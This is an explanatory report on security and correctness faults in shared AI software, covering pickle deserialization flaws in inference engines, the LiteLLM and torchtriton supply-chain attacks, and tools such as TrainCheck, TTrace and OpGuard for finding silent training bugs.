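A program has to turn an object in its memory, such as a request, into a string of bytes before saving it or sending it to another program. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which can handle almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can include function calls, so whoever writes a pickle can run code on the computer that reads it. A format such as JSON holds only text, numbers and simple structures made from them, so reading it does not run anything.

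Pickle is a convenient and fairly safe way to pass data between parts of one program on one machine. Inference engines have many such parts, including a scheduler and a worker process for each chip. Several engines pass messages between these parts with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If an engine accepts these messages from other machines without checking who sent them, anyone who can connect can take control of the process. They could then steal the model, users' prompts or passwords.

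Unpickling a message runs any instructions hidden in it, so checking the message afterward is too late. LMDeploy, one of the smaller engines, checked that a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, found this flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with its Llama models. Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

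| Disclosed | Project | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format |
| May 2025 | vLLM | Made its new engine, V1, the default in place of V0 |
| May 2025 | NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| June 2025 | Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| Late 2025 | SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
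| Late 2025 | Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research engine | None |

The last two rows give the state of the repairs when Oligo published its overall account.

At least part of the pattern spread through copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's account shows only that Meta's flaw was the first one its researchers found, though The Hacker News, a security news site, calls it the root cause. Oligo shows similar code but no copied file for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, so their programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

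The repairs also protect users to different degrees. Switching to JSON or MessagePack removes the danger if the program accepts only plain data. NVIDIA's check works only while the key stays secret. Oligo describes vLLM's flaw as fixed, whereas The Hacker News points out that vLLM avoided it by changing the default engine. Anyone who switched back to the earlier engine, V0, still had the flaw, as did any unrepaired fork of V0.

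Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in use. Much unrelated software also uses ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable engines. Oligo lists well-known organisations that have adopted SGLang, including xAI, but adopting it does not mean that outsiders could reach their servers. Oligo describes no real attack that used ShadowMQ.

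### The same flaw in newer features

Publicity about ShadowMQ did not end the problem. Several projects had similar flaws in 2026:

- **LightLLM:** INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, describes one in the mode that uses separate machines to process prompts and generate answers. This engine received the pickled data through WebSocket connections, not ZeroMQ.
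- **SGLang:** Orca Security found three more unsafe uses of this kind. Two of them let outsiders run code on servers that expose certain features to the network. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, described another in a backup system for mixture-of-experts models.
- **LMDeploy:** The late check described by VulnCheck was in messages between machines that share the work of serving one model. Version 0.16.0 fixed it.

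Most of these flaws are in features that spread a model's work over several machines. These features send messages across a network that would otherwise stay inside one computer, and pickle is much more dangerous over a network. Copying is probably only part of the explanation, because different teams were adding similar features and choosing the same easy way to send Python objects. Removing the copied file from one project would therefore not have prevented the next flaw.

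LMCache is an open-source program that stores key-value caches so that several copies of an engine such as vLLM can reuse them. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on an LMCache server by sending it a single message, without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the flaw was in every version from 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. Version 0.3.9 came out in October 2025, a year after Meta fixed the same kind of flaw in Llama Stack.

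JFrog rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, but only for servers that other machines can reach. By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine, and LMCache opens no network connection when it runs inside a single vLLM process. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, set the server to accept connections from anywhere. The official containers (ready-made packages of a program and everything it needs) also ran LMCache with full administrator rights.

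No fix was available on the day of disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a database entry published on 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. This version replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only approved types of data. The new example deployment accepts only local connections, and the containers no longer run with administrator rights. Operators who copied the old example keep its open network setting after upgrading unless they edit their copy.

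It is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked their server. The day before, a GitHub user had filed six other security reports about LMCache, some alleging that one customer could read another's cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of these reports when JFrog disclosed the flaw.

### The false PyTorch dependency of 2022

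Python users usually install software with pip, which downloads packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can register an unused package name there. In December 2022, an outsider registered one to get a malicious package installed alongside PyTorch, without changing PyTorch's own code.

PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions the project produces every day, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept the real package in its own index, but an outsider registered the same name on PyPI. When both indexes offered a package with that name, pip chose the one from PyPI, according to SecurityWeek. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

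According to PyTorch (2022), the false package reached people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December. It collected files and information about the computer and sent them to an outside server. The stable versions of PyTorch were not affected. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, the malicious program ran only when a user's code loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default.

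Wiz (2022), a security company, reported that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a harmless package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could take the name.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The best-documented recent cases involve LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM does not train or run models itself. It is an attractive target because it often holds a company's passwords for several AI services, and many other packages install it automatically.

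The attack began when a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this gave the attackers access to their company. LiteLLM's automatic build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a fixed version and ran it in the same environment as the rest of the build, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. On 24 March the attackers used these passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

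The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even in a program that never used LiteLLM. According to Trend Micro, another security company, the code was discovered because the attackers made a programming error that started processes in an endless loop and crashed a machine. Without that error, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

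Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) links to an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. NHS Digital (2026) gives a longer period, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because PyPI quarantined the packages and holds the download records.

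PyPI also used the downloads to estimate that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and so took the newest one automatically. There were more than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. The number of victims is much harder to estimate, because automated tests inflate download counts.

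Many users had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. SOCRadar (2026), a security company, lists the agent framework CrewAI and the machine-learning tool MLflow among the packages that could install LiteLLM.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor did not answer questions about the claim.

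Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A fault in shared software can therefore put a closed lab's secrets at risk even if the lab never installs that software. There is no public evidence that the attackers used LiteLLM to reach any lab's model weights or training systems.

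InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. Hudson Rock linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung and Cisco. SOCRadar warns against attributing all of these exposures to LiteLLM, because the attackers had collected data for five days, starting with the Trivy attack. A company's appearance in the archive also doesn't show that anyone used its passwords.

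### LiteLLM in October 2026 and other cases

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the parts of its build system, replaced long-lived publishing passwords and began signing its container images. A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. In October, attackers published another malicious version, this time through LiteLLM's official release system.

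Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's final account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.
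3. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. In the week of 21 October, the company relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish a release.
4. On 21 October, the attacker redirected the release system to malicious code, used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

LiteLLM's own system then built and signed the malicious version. Checking the signature would not have protected users, because the signature showed where the release came from, not whether its contents were safe. The company first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, but that explanation was wrong.

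The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026). The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The October attack also compromised the official container, whose users had been safe in March because its dependencies had fixed versions.

In May 2026, attackers also published a malicious version of mistralai, the AI developer Mistral's Python library for calling its models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code ran when a program loaded the library. The same campaign involved more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service without using the mistralai package.

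PyPI describes a cycle in which malicious code steals developers' publishing credentials, which attackers then use to tamper with more packages. The malicious code in these cases was written to steal information, but the same method could deliver altered code for training or serving models.

### Storing weights without pickle

PyTorch's traditional format for saved weights is also based on pickle, so a downloaded model file can contain malicious code. Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer alternative. A safetensors file consists of the length of a header, the header in JSON, and the weights as raw numbers. The header gives the name, number format, dimensions and position in the file of each block of weights.

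Suppose a file contains one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in BF16. Each number takes two bytes, so the header lists the matrix at bytes 0 to 33,554,432 of the data section. The loading program checks that the size and position match, then copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to specify a function call. Programs can also load one matrix without reading the rest of the file, which is useful when several chips share a model.

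Safetensors protects only the loading of weights. It would not have prevented ShadowMQ or the LMCache flaw, which involved messages between running programs, or the tampered LiteLLM packages. Some models come with their own Python code, which Transformers runs if the user allows it, and this code can be malicious even if the weights are in a safe format. Safetensors also cannot detect weights that someone has deliberately trained to behave badly, since these are ordinary numbers.

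PyTorch has also made its older format safer. Since version 2.6, it has loaded weight files by default in a restricted mode that allows only certain types of object. Earlier versions offered this mode as an option, but a flaw in it could still let a malicious file run code.

### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Developers can avoid many tampered releases by pinning versions. A pin works best with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If even one byte changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects the file. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the version and hash of every package, including those that other packages depend on.

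A version label without a hash may not always refer to the same build, because a project can move the label from one build to another. In October, the container labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to LiteLLM's malicious build. Pinning also has to cover the tools that build the software. Pinning Trivy to a trustworthy version would probably have protected LiteLLM in March.

Another defence is to refuse any release less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both of LiteLLM's malicious releases, which PyPI quarantined within hours. It might not have kept out the fake torchtriton, which people could install for up to five days. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, by scanning new packages or installing them first.

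The larger difficulty is that a developer who upgrades slowly avoids most tampered releases but keeps known vulnerabilities for longer. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later version once it had been verified. But Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, describes two flaws in all versions before 1.83.9 that could let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM gateway take it over. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the tampered releases but still had both flaws. PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

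## How faults are found, fixed and passed on to users

A developer who waits before upgrading relies on other people to find the faults in a new release. These include the project's maintainers, who check proposed changes, and users who notice something looks wrong. Some faults still go unnoticed for years.

Most public evidence about this work comes from open projects and university researchers. ByteDance has also described how it debugs its own training runs. Closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have published only a few individual cases.

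### From a proposed change to a release

Most of the shared projects accept changes through GitHub. A programmer submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. The project's computers automatically test the changed code, a practice called continuous integration. A maintainer, someone with permission to change the official code, reads the request and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. Most users get an accepted change with the next release.

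A fault in PyTorch's embedding code passed through all these stages. A language model begins by looking up each token's row in the embedding table, a large table of weights. In the backward pass, a kernel computes the gradients for those rows. PyTorch's developers rewrote this kernel in 2018 to make it more efficient and replace outdated GPU instructions. According to Zhou and colleagues, who built ByteDance's debugging tool OpGuard, the rewrite introduced a race condition, a mistake that makes the result depend on the timing of threads.

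In a simple race condition, one thread has to add 2 to a stored total of 5 and another has to add 3. If one waits for the other to finish, the total becomes 10. If both read the 5 before either writes its answer, the total ends up as 7 or 8, depending on which thread writes last.

The race condition in PyTorch's kernel appeared only with rare patterns of tokens and changed only a few rows. To find it, a reviewer would have had to work through the possible thread orderings, and a small test would almost always have passed. The fault was about seven years old when ByteDance traced a failed run to it.

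### Who maintains the projects

PyTorch, vLLM and DeepSpeed belong to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation. It began accepting projects besides PyTorch in April 2025. PyTorch (2026) listed four projects in February, and by the summer there were six. The other three are Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines; Helion, a language for writing kernels; and safetensors, a format for storing weights. The list was the same in December, when Simpson (2026) argued in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that open-source AI advances most reliably when people collaborate openly on shared infrastructure.

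The foundation handles money, membership, events and shared test machines. An executive director runs it with a governing board. A technical advisory council coordinates work between projects. Working groups cover testing, security, AI chips, the use of several cloud providers and the wider group of related projects. Each project's maintainers decide which code to accept, and paying for membership does not by itself give a company a say over individual changes.

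Companies also have influence because they employ people who do the work. Joe Spisak, a core maintainer of PyTorch, is a product director at Meta. The advisory council's chair, Luca Antiga, is chief technology officer of Lightning AI. Employees of IBM, Meta and Hugging Face wrote PyTorch's September 2026 article *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM*, on how vLLM should support different chips.

Companies also provide test machines, because a project could hardly test code for expensive chips without them. Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA all contribute to the foundation's testing system, which PyTorch considers unsustainable without such help.

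Other important projects are outside the foundation. NVIDIA runs Megatron-LM and Google runs JAX. SGLang is one of more than 100 projects in what PyTorch calls its ecosystem, but the foundation does not host it.

The maintainers have a lot to review. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contained 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. A new version comes out about every two weeks, so this is roughly 42 changes a day. PyTorch's developers made 4,415 changes in the second quarter of 2026, or about 49 a day, according to the PyTorch Foundation. The number of open problem reports fell over the same period, so the maintainers were at least closing reports faster than new ones arrived.

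None of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the changes. New contributors may know a chip or model better than the maintainers, but they are less familiar with the rest of the code. AI tools also make changes easier to write. If the number of proposals grows faster than the time available for review, each one will get less attention, unless AI tools also do some of the reviewing.

### Five days on one kernel

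ByteDance ran into the PyTorch race condition while training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an unusual gradient norm triggered an alert. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run, switching features on and off and replacing kernels, but made no progress.

The losses of the faulty run and a correct one were identical up to step 3,080 and first differed at step 3,081, by only 0.00001. The race condition had damaged a few rows of the embedding table on one GPU. The next forward pass read those rows, and the error spread to other GPUs.

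When the engineers repeated the run, the symptoms appeared at a different step and in different layers. They examined the forward pass where the symptoms became visible, but the race had happened in the backward pass of the previous step. An early version of OpGuard helped them find the cause in about 15 minutes. It identified the operation that first read the damaged rows, and the engineers then traced the fault to the kernel with two quick experiments.

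Engineers who notice a problem may not know whether the shared software caused it. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from GitHub reports. The user's own code caused 32% of the errors and frameworks caused another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, and compilers 8%. About half of the errors therefore came from layers that developers commonly share. The sample contains only well-documented errors that someone had already solved, so the true proportions may differ.

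Errors from defective chips are especially easy to confuse with software faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by ByteDance engineers, describes ten training runs started from the same saved model. At least six had sudden jumps in the loss, but at different steps. The engineers took the varying steps as a sign of faulty hardware, and the cause turned out to be a defective GPU. But the PyTorch race also appeared at different steps in different runs. A better test is whether the errors always come from the same chip, since a software race can occur on any chip.

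Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Some chips produced wrong results only for particular data, and one failed only about once in 100 million repetitions of the calculation that had exposed it. Zheng and colleagues' system therefore reruns the actual training work. It runs the same data on two halves of the cluster and compares the results, which adds about 3% to the running time. It then compares the suspect group of chips with a healthy one in more detail. By July 2026 the system had dealt with 40 incidents.

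### TrainCheck's learned rules

TrainCheck, the tool presented in *Training with Confidence*, checks a training run against rules that correct programs obey. It derives the rules automatically:

1. It runs programs that are thought to be correct, such as PyTorch's official examples. It records their function calls, changes to the model and optimizer, and details such as the step number and each chip's role.
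2. It uses five templates to produce possible rules. For example, two values must always match, or certain functions must run in a fixed order.
3. It searches the records for cases where each possible rule holds and cases where it fails.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.
5. During a real training run, it records only what the remaining rules require and reports any violation.

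The DeepSpeed bug in BLOOM's training shows why the fourth step matters. Tensor parallelism splits most of a model's matrices across GPUs, but each GPU keeps a full copy of the small normalisation layers. These copies should stay identical, but DeepSpeed clipped their gradients on only the first GPU, so they slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and BLOOM's developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating something else.

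The rule that weights must match across GPUs is usually false, because most matrices are split. In TrainCheck's records, it failed 38 times for every time it held. A tool that kept only rules with a good success rate would have discarded it, but TrainCheck found, from a run on two GPUs, that the rule always held for weights that were not split. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck reported it in the third step, just after clipping had first taken effect.

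In a test on 20 silent errors from real projects, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step of the fault's first effect. Methods that check for unusual loss or accuracy together found only two of the 20. TrainCheck missed a miscalculation that stopped training too early and a fault in the code that saves the model.

Six of the 20 errors came from the collection the researchers had studied while designing the tool. The other 14 were new, which makes the result more convincing, but the researchers still chose cases they could reproduce.

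TrainCheck also helped find the causes of six unsolved problems, five in DeepSpeed and one in Accelerate, a Hugging Face library. Users had already reported the symptoms, so these cases show that the tool helps with diagnosis but not that it would have detected the problems first. In the Accelerate case, the optimizer held an old copy of the weights, so training never changed the model. TrainCheck reported 100 rule violations, 52 of them related to this problem. Most of the rest came from rules that suited the example program but not the user's model, so someone still had to sort through the violations.

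### TTrace's single-chip reference

The tool TTrace looks for mistakes in how a distributed-training library divides up the work. It compares the distributed program with a simpler version that runs on one chip. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance have all used or adapted Megatron-LM, so a mistake there could affect several large developers.

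The comparison has to allow for rounding. TTrace measures the difference between a reference tensor A (a block of numbers) and the corresponding tensor B as

relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and B is (3, 4.1), the difference has size 0.1 and A has size 5, so the relative error is 2%.

A single limit for the whole model would not work, since rounding errors build up from layer to layer. If ε is the relative rounding error of the number format, the expected error after L layers is at most roughly proportional to L × ε. The proof assumes that no layer greatly magnifies small changes to its input, which is likely for a transformer with fresh random weights. TTrace estimates the limits by experiment:

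1. It runs the single-chip program twice, changing the input in the second run by about as much as rounding would. The resulting differences show how much disagreement to expect at each point in the model.
2. The developer adds labels that specify how the distributed program splits each layer.
3. TTrace runs one training step in both programs with the same starting weights and data.
4. It joins the pieces from different chips into complete tensors and compares them with the reference. It reports any difference that is larger than expected.
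5. To find the source, it gives each part of the model the same new input in both programs. An error in an early layer then can't spread to later ones, so only the faulty part disagrees.

In one Megatron-LM bug, tensor parallelism selected the wrong word embeddings. Later layers reduced much of the error, and the loss took more than 4,000 steps to differ by 3% from the correct run. Finding the bug from the loss curve took 6 hours and 40 minutes, while finding it with TTrace took 54 seconds. In the two bugs the researchers examined most closely, the errors were around 100 times machine epsilon (ε), far above normal rounding error.

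TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and its companion library Transformer Engine. They then tried many combinations of parallelism in the latest versions and found three more. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by publication. One left copies of the normalisation weights out of sync, much like the BLOOM bug. Another gave wrong gradients only when tensor parallelism was combined with context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips.

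### OpGuard's exact comparison

OpGuard allows no difference at all between two runs. It therefore has to remove harmless sources of variation first:

1. It fixes the random numbers, the order of the data, the choice of kernels and the order in which chips add up gradients.
2. A short trial run finds operations that both programs share, such as an attention layer, even if they use different kernels to carry them out.
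3. During the full run, OpGuard records a 32-bit fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each operation.
4. It matches the two records, allowing for operations that one program merges or runs in a different order.
5. It reports the first operation whose fingerprints differ. Everything it compared before that point was identical.

OpGuard computes a tensor's fingerprint by combining all its numbers with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1010 XOR 0110 is 1100. If one bit changes and the first string becomes 1011, the result is 1101. A single changed bit therefore always changes the fingerprint, and two random errors cancel out only about once in four billion cases. But XOR ignores order, so swapping two numbers leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

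OpGuard helped ByteDance engineers diagnose all 20 production cases in which they used it. In the 11 cases with reliable records, ordinary debugging had taken 4 hours to 14 days, whereas OpGuard took 5 to 30 minutes. The OpGuard times are rough estimates by the engineers, who already had a suspicious run to examine.

The cases included several race conditions in kernels, two defective chips and a bug that reset part of the optimizer when training resumed. In another case, two correct runs differed only because the machines were connected differently, which changed the order in which numbers were added. An exact comparison can show where two programs begin to differ, but an engineer still has to decide whether either is wrong.

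Zhou and colleagues also tried OpGuard on ten problems in Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and Transformers. It identified the right operation in eight, including four that had long been unsolved. In one of the other two, the programs had prepared their input differently, so their results already differed at the first operation OpGuard could compare.

### Costs and shared mistakes

| Method | Cost | What it needs | What it can miss |
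|---|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Usually less than 2% extra time with 100 rules, but up to 60% for very small models | Correct examples that use the same features | Faults inside kernels or code that PyTorch's compiler has changed |
| TTrace | A few short runs before training | A model small enough for one chip, and labels for how it is divided | Rare faults, and errors no larger than rounding |
| OpGuard | 25% to 45% extra time in its usual mode, and up to 95% when it checks every operation | A second run that should give identical numbers | Faults that affect both runs in the same way |

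How well TrainCheck detects errors depends heavily on the examples it learns from. When it learned from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings, it detected 91% of the errors it was capable of finding. This fell to 76% when it learned from five randomly chosen tutorials. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained a mixture-of-experts model, so the tool could rarely learn rules for such models.

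Zhou and colleagues tested TTrace on ByteDance's 20 cases. Only four had a version that could run on one GPU, so the researchers supplied other references for the rest. TTrace detected a problem in 11 cases but narrowed it down only to about 46 kernels on average. It missed very small errors and intermittent races. Zhou and colleagues had developed a competing tool, and they ran this comparison on the kind of cases it was designed for.

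All three methods can fail if the reference contains the same fault. If every example program averages the loss incorrectly, TrainCheck has no basis for flagging the error. If TTrace's single-chip program calls the same faulty kernel as the distributed one, both get the same wrong answer.

OpGuard can find some faults by comparing two runs of the same program, and it used this method in nine of the 20 ByteDance cases. The method works for a race condition or a defective chip because the error is unlikely to happen in exactly the same way twice. It cannot reveal an ordinary logic mistake, because both runs share it.

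A separately written program is less likely to share the mistake. Limozin and colleagues, for instance, used verl to confirm the fault that made DeepSpeed discard micro-batches. But a separately written program usually also rounds differently, which can hide small errors. Developers therefore need more than one reference to detect both shared mistakes and small errors.

### After the fix

Once engineers know the cause, the repair is often quick, and in the ByteDance cases it typically took fewer than ten lines of code. The maintainers still have to review it, and they need a test that would have detected the original fault. An attempted fix led to DeepSpeed's lost micro-batches, so a repair needs as careful a review as any other change.

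The next release includes the fix, but each lab has to install it. Labs that pin an older version don't get the fix, and those that maintain a fork may never merge it. Labs can have good reasons to wait, since an upgrade in the middle of a long training run may alter rounding or introduce a new fault, making later problems harder to explain. ByteDance's engineers use OpGuard to check some changes before adopting them, including new compilers, new kinds of chip and new ways of dividing a model. Smaller developers may have neither a suitable reference run nor the staff to investigate differences.

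If a fault in an inference engine makes answers worse, new answers should improve as soon as the operator installs the fix. Fixing a fault in training software does not repair models already trained with it, because the fault has changed their weights. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models starts from the damaged weights, even if their own software never had the fault.

BLOOM's developers found the clipping bug early enough to repair the model. They spent nine days merging the diverged copies of the normalisation layers and dealing with the effects. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to estimate the harm. Merging the copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. BLOOM was far larger, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that the bug would have done more harm if the developers had found it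 later.

Most training faults leave no separate copies to merge, so the developer has to retrain the model, continue training in the hope of correcting the damage, or accept a slightly worse model. Retraining is reasonable for a small fine-tuned model but much harder to justify for one that took months to train.

### Finding the affected models

Users also need to know whether a newly discovered fault affected them, but developers have no routine way to find out which finished models it affected. Knowing the faulty library's name and version helps but is not enough, as two of the cases show.

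The fault that made DeepSpeed discard micro-batches depended on known settings, so a developer who had saved those settings and the DeepSpeed version could tell fairly reliably whether a model was affected. PyTorch's embedding race is much harder to trace. A developer who had recorded the PyTorch version could tell that the faulty kernel was available, but not whether the race happened or which rows it changed. Finding out would require repeating the training with the same data and comparing the results, and even then the race might not happen again.

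A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, would help with the first kind of fault. It lists the packages in a product with their versions and often a hash of each file. NVIDIA's list of the contents of its training package partly serves this purpose. To be useful for a trained model, an inventory would also need to include the settings, chip types and private changes for each stage of training, and the developer would need to keep it for as long as people use the model. Ordinary inventories also miss most copied code, although a hash can identify a copied file that nobody has edited.

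Security advisories give a fault a permanent number and list the affected versions, so a program can compare them with an inventory of the user's software and warn the user. This works reasonably well for the vulnerabilities in vLLM and LMCache. But a wrong average or a missing gradient usually gives an attacker no advantage, so it does not count as a vulnerability. Users then have to notice the fix in a long list of changes and work out for themselves whether it matters.

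Projects could publish similar notices for serious errors in results. A useful notice would list the versions and settings that trigger the fault, describe its likely effect on a model and include a short test for the fault. Developers of forks could run the test even if their version numbers no longer matched the original project's.

### What proofs can cover

A machine-checked proof could prevent some faults from reaching users. It shows that a statement is true for every input within stated limits, while an ordinary test tries only a limited number of inputs. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

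This method suits faults like the overflow in vLLM's Mamba kernel. A proof would have to show that the starting position of every slot fits in 32 bits. On AI21's server the highest slot should have started at position 6,251,840,000, which is too large. The attempted proof would have failed and revealed the bug without anyone having to fill the server with requests.

Proving that a whole training program is correct is much harder. The TTrace paper considers translating the distributed and single-chip programs into formulas and proving them equal. It rejects this approach because formulas could not be extracted from complex programs with handwritten kernels, and because proofs involving functions such as exponentials take a great deal of computation. The formulas would also have treated the values as exact real numbers, whereas the chips round them.

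A narrower proof is more practical. Zhou and colleagues describe TrainVerify, a 2025 system that proves a plan for dividing a model among chips is mathematically equivalent to the original model. It could reject a plan that leaves out a necessary exchange of gradients. It does not check the code that carries out the plan, so a correct plan could still run on a faulty kernel.

A proof also depends on someone stating the right requirement. A proof that a program never reads outside its memory would not detect the loss-averaging mistake, because the code can give the wrong answer without breaking any memory rule. To catch it, the requirement would have to state that every counted token has equal weight in the whole batch. If the programmer misunderstands the formula and writes the same mistake into the requirement, the proof will succeed even though the calculation is wrong.

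## Whether sharing software raises or lowers the total risk

A lab that writes its own training and serving code avoids other people's mistakes but gives up their tests and fixes. Comparing the risks of private and shared code directly would require knowing how often each fails. Closed labs don't publish their failure rates, and open projects can list only the faults that someone has found. The available evidence is therefore indirect and consists of an old argument about Windows, experiments in which many people or AI systems wrote the same program separately, and recent tests of AI-written kernels.

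### Five claims behind the concern

The case against sharing needs five claims to be true of the same fault:

1. Several labs run the same code.
2. The code contains faults that tests miss.
3. The labs' settings trigger the same fault.
4. Nobody corrects the fault before the labs release their models.
5. Harm to many models at once is worse than the same harm spread out.

Even closed labs may share code with other labs, because a lab that replaces an engine usually keeps the framework, the compiler or the chip maker's libraries underneath it. Anthropic reportedly has its own engine on Amazon's chips, and DeepSeek has rewritten much of its fork of vLLM. Faults in the underlying software have reached both OpenAI and Anthropic.

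Private code also contains faults that tests miss, and probably more of them, so hidden faults alone are no reason to avoid shared code. But extra users help only if they can see that something is wrong. People report crashes, but a slightly wrong loss curve looks normal to everyone, which is how the fault that made DeepSpeed discard micro-batches lasted 19 months. Kernels are especially prone to this kind of error. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised kernels depend on unstated conditions about tensor shapes, memory layout and the chip's resources. A user who breaks one of these conditions may get corrupted output without a warning.

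For accidental faults, the claim about triggers is the weakest. The overflow in vLLM's Mamba kernel and the XLA fault each have only one known victim. Still, defaults and published recipes push labs towards similar settings, and some mistakes, such as averaging the loss wrongly, occur under ordinary settings. Attackers who exploit flaws like those in ShadowMQ can trigger them deliberately.

An update can fix a faulty inference engine, so corrections come too late mainly for training faults. Large labs monitor their training runs closely and can catch some of these faults before release, but any they miss remain in the finished model.

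Whether a shared fault does more harm than separate faults depends on how easy it is to notice. If the same fault crashes systems at ten labs on the same day, everyone notices and one repair helps them all, whereas ten separate faults would need ten investigations. But a silent error that makes models slightly worse does more harm when all of them share it, because testers can't find it by comparing the models and users have no better model to switch to.

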